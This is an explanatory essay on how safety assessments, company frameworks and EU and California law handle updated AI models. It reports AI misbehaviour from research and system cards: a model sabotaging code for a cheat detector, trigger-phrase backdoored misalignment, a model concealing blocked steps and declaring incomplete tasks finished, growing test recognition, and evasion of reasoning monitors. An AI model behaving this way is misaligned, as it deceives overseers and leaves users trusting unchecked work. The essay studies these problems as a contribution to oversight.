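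| Elapsed time | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | Decision every 6 months on whether to update the report | No fixed interval in the assessment rules |
| New tools or wider access | No separate trigger between reports | Yes, if significant | No separate trigger for an unchanged model |

Small gains can add up, so it matters which earlier model a company uses for comparison. Suppose a gain of 10 points on a benchmark counts as material, and each update adds 3 points. Google compares each version with the last one that had a full assessment, so the fourth update, 12 points above that baseline, would count as material. If Google compared each version with the one just before it, no update ever would. Anthropic similarly compares a model with those it has already analysed, but an analysis in a system card, the safety report that usually accompanies a new model, is enough to reset the baseline.

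An update that changes a model's behaviour but not its abilities can fall below every capability trigger. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 made the model flatter users without noticeably improving its ability to design weapons. Revised standing instructions or a small round of training for a friendlier tone might also go unassessed until the next periodic report. OpenAI may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, but its framework doesn't commit it to doing so every time.

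### GPT-4.1 and the missing system card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on April 14, 2025, without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", so it wouldn't get one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that system cards are the industry's main tool for transparency about safety testing. When GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT in May, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, argued that the model added no new ways to interact with it and was no more intelligent than o3, which OpenAI had already assessed.

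That is a reasonable argument about capability. If o3 can't help a novice make a biological weapon, a weaker model with the same kinds of input probably can't either. But it doesn't support claims about how GPT-4.1 behaves, because a less capable model can still be more willing to deceive a user or follow a harmful request. OpenAI could have published a short card that relied on o3's results for capability and reported new results for behaviour.

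California has since required this kind of disclosure for some models. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a report with each new or "substantially modified" frontier model and explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial. The law defines frontier models by training compute, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, so a developer can't avoid the requirement just by arguing that a more intelligent model exists. OpenAI has never published GPT-4.1's training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether the law would have covered it.

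### The European rules

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties with fines on August 2, 2026, and providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has it. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed.

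A signatory has to update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". Possible causes include further training, new tools, more computing power per answer, or the discovery that an earlier test was unreliable. If the cause is the company's own update, the company has to finish the new assessment before releasing that update. As in the type approval of vehicle software, the company makes the first judgement about whether its change matters.

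For its most capable models, a signatory also sends the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. The signatory can skip an update if it will release a more capable model within a month, if the current model hasn't changed in relevant ways, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". Under the Code, relevant changes include changes to a model's capabilities, its tendencies, and the tools and access it has. OpenAI's version of the exemption for unchanged models mentions only capabilities. A model that had become more deceptive but no more capable would therefore be exempt under OpenAI's wording but not under the Code.

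To count as similarly safe, a model must raise no materially different risk scenarios, score no more than negligibly higher than a reference model on light benchmarks, and have no known differences that could increase the risk. The reference model must have gone through a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code. This requirement prevents a long chain of versions, each justified only by comparison with the one before. The condition about known differences protects less, because a company that hasn't tested for deception won't know whether the two models differ in it.

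Different rules on responsibility apply when one company modifies another's model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that the company making the change becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. This suggested threshold doesn't apply to a laboratory's updates to its own model, which the guidelines treat as part of the same model's lifecycle.

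### How little training can change a model

The amount of compute used to update a model is a poor guide to how much its behaviour has changed, even though it is a convenient measure for assigning responsibility. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To*. They fine-tuned two chat models on a standard set of harmless instructions and answers, then gave them 330 harmful requests. The share of harmful responses rose from 5.5% to about 32% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to about 16% for a small version of Meta's Llama 2. Both models are long out of date, but the results show that training on data no reviewer would have flagged can make a model more likely to give harmful responses.

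In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security holes without mentioning them. When asked eight selected questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a wider set of questions chosen in advance, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

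When the user in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a security class, the model did not become misaligned. The original model had apparently learned something about harmful intent. In another version of the experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when a trigger phrase was present. The resulting model was misaligned when a prompt contained that phrase and seemed normal otherwise, so repeating the old safety tests would not have revealed the misalignment.

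Betley and colleagues found a weaker version of the effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba. If each of the 6,000 training examples was about 500 tokens (pieces of text) long, they fine-tuned the model on 3 million tokens. Alibaba originally trained the Qwen2.5 models on about 18 trillion. Compute for a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the fine-tuning used about one six-millionth of the original compute. The Commission's guide is one-third, some two million times more.

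Newer models are also vulnerable. Betley and colleagues found GPT-4.1 more susceptible than GPT-4o, and in a later version of their work, published in *Nature* in 2026, they reported misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases. The misalignment appeared only after the harmful training, so this doesn't mean that GPT-4.1 was unsafe as released. But a comparison of the two models' intelligence would miss this difference in susceptibility.

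These researchers chose their training data to study the problem, and a laboratory wouldn't deliberately train a product on sabotaged code. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) came closer to ordinary practice. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in some of Anthropic's real training environments. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in unrelated tests, and in 12% of attempts it tried to sabotage code for a tool meant to detect cheating. Safety training based on chats made the model behave well in chats, but much of the misalignment remained when it worked as an agent.

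### When good behaviour carries over

Training a model to behave well on one task can also improve its behaviour on others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained an older Claude model to advise users on ethical dilemmas that the users themselves had to resolve. On a test that put the model itself in fictional dilemmas, its misbehaviour fell to about zero. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

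Training directly on cases like those in the test also raised the test score but didn't improve the results of separate audits. As with SMIRK's rejected construction worker, passing a test after training on similar examples is weak evidence that the fault is fixed, much weaker than passing a very different test.

In both the experiments with insecure code and the work on Claude, training on one narrow task changed behaviour in situations that looked unrelated. Whether the change was good or bad depended on what the model learned from the examples, which the researchers could establish only by testing. Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", so a developer can't assume that an improvement extends beyond the cases tested.

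### From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra

A recent update to OpenAI's most capable public model shows how hard it is to decide which test results to keep. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The update, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November.

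According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests it more often failed to mention what had blocked its work, such as a missing file. The system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), adds that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

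| Earlier conclusion about GPT-6 Astra | Does it carry over to GPT-6.2 Astra? |
|---|---|
| It needs the safeguards for a Critical cyber capability | Yes, unless new tests show a lower capability |
| Isolated networks limit what it can reach | Mostly, though a more capable model may find new ways out |
| Monitors that read its reasoning catch misbehaviour | Only after new tests of the monitors |
| It misbehaves rarely in alignment tests | The scores do, but they are weaker evidence about real use |
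| Its final report mentions what it couldn't do | No, this became less reliable |

The fourth row is the least obvious, but invented figures can illustrate it. Suppose the old model misbehaves in 4% of the tasks it takes to be real and never in tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises 25% of the tests, its measured rate is 3% (0.75 × 4%). Suppose the new model recognises 50% of the tests and also has a measured rate of 3%. Its rate in tasks it takes to be real must then be 6% (0.5 × 6% = 3%), so misbehaviour in real use has risen by half although the measured rate is unchanged. A model that recognises a test might not change its behaviour at all, but OpenAI would need to compare results on recognised and unrecognised tests before it could conclude from equal scores that the new model is as safe as the old one.

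The missing reports matter most when nobody watches the work. If an agent checking 40 invoices can't open one file but reports only that the check is complete, the user may pay an invoice that nobody has checked. OpenAI found that added instructions in Codex, its programming tool, substantially reduce these omissions. The instructions are part of Codex, not the model, so developers who use GPT-6.2 Astra in their own products have to add similar ones and test whether they work.

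It can also be unclear which version a result describes. Early testers complained that the GPT-6.2 models got stuck in unproductive loops and declared tasks finished too soon. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI believes some of those testers had used versions without last-minute improvements. If so, their complaints may not apply to the released model. Likewise, a favourable safety test on an earlier candidate supports the release only if later changes didn't affect what the test measured.

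The Critical rating also limits the use of capability triggers, because OpenAI's framework has no higher cyber level for a successor to cross. A further gain in skill can't change the rating, but the existing safeguards may no longer be good enough. OpenAI had begun to pay more attention to the adequacy of its safeguards before GPT-6.2. In August, it paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks after a security incident and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states that the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and described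 full safety cases as a goal to work towards.

### Safety cases that update with the model

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to keep safety cases up to date. Each claim is linked to data about the current system, so that software can flag the claim when the data no longer support it.

It combines two methods from self-driving cars. The first is a safety argument that a computer can check for consistency with the system's current state. The second is the safety performance indicator, a measurement tied to a particular claim, with a set limit. For a claim that GPT-6.2 Astra reports obstacles, the indicator might be the share of test tasks in which it omits them, with a limit of 5%. If a new version omitted them in 8%, the software would flag that claim and every claim that relied on it. People would then decide whether to retrain the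 model, add a safeguard or withdraw the claim.

When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it already records foreseeable conditions under which its justification might stop holding. Turning those conditions into indicators that alert someone when one is met would make the justification less likely to lapse unnoticed.

The proposal still depends on choosing the right indicators. A system that tracked only alignment scores would have shown little change between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. To catch the rise in test recognition, its designers would have had to measure recognition separately and link it to every claim that relied on those scores. Cârlan and colleagues stress that the first argument has to be correct. They demonstrated their system on a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities. OpenAI can't make that argument for Astra, so its case has to rest on safeguards,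 which are harder to reduce to one score because attackers keep looking for ways around them.

Collecting evidence continuously also takes a lot of computing power and engineers' time. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring during training and testing uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored. Engineers have to write and maintain the links between claims and data, and investigate false alarms. If there are too many false alarms, staff may start dismissing them, as British train drivers did with the signal buzzer.

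Some evidence takes longer to gather than the time between updates, however much a company spends. Suppose a company updates its model every month, and one claim depends on a six-week study of whether the model helps novices with laboratory work. Each study would end after the company had replaced the version being tested. The company could release updates less often, or it could assume the worse result, as OpenAI has done when it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a capability threshold. Assuming the worse result is practical for a dangerous capability, because the company can add the safeguards that the higher capability level requires. It is much less practical for honesty, because a company that assumed its model might deceive people would have to check all the work it hoped to delegate to the model.
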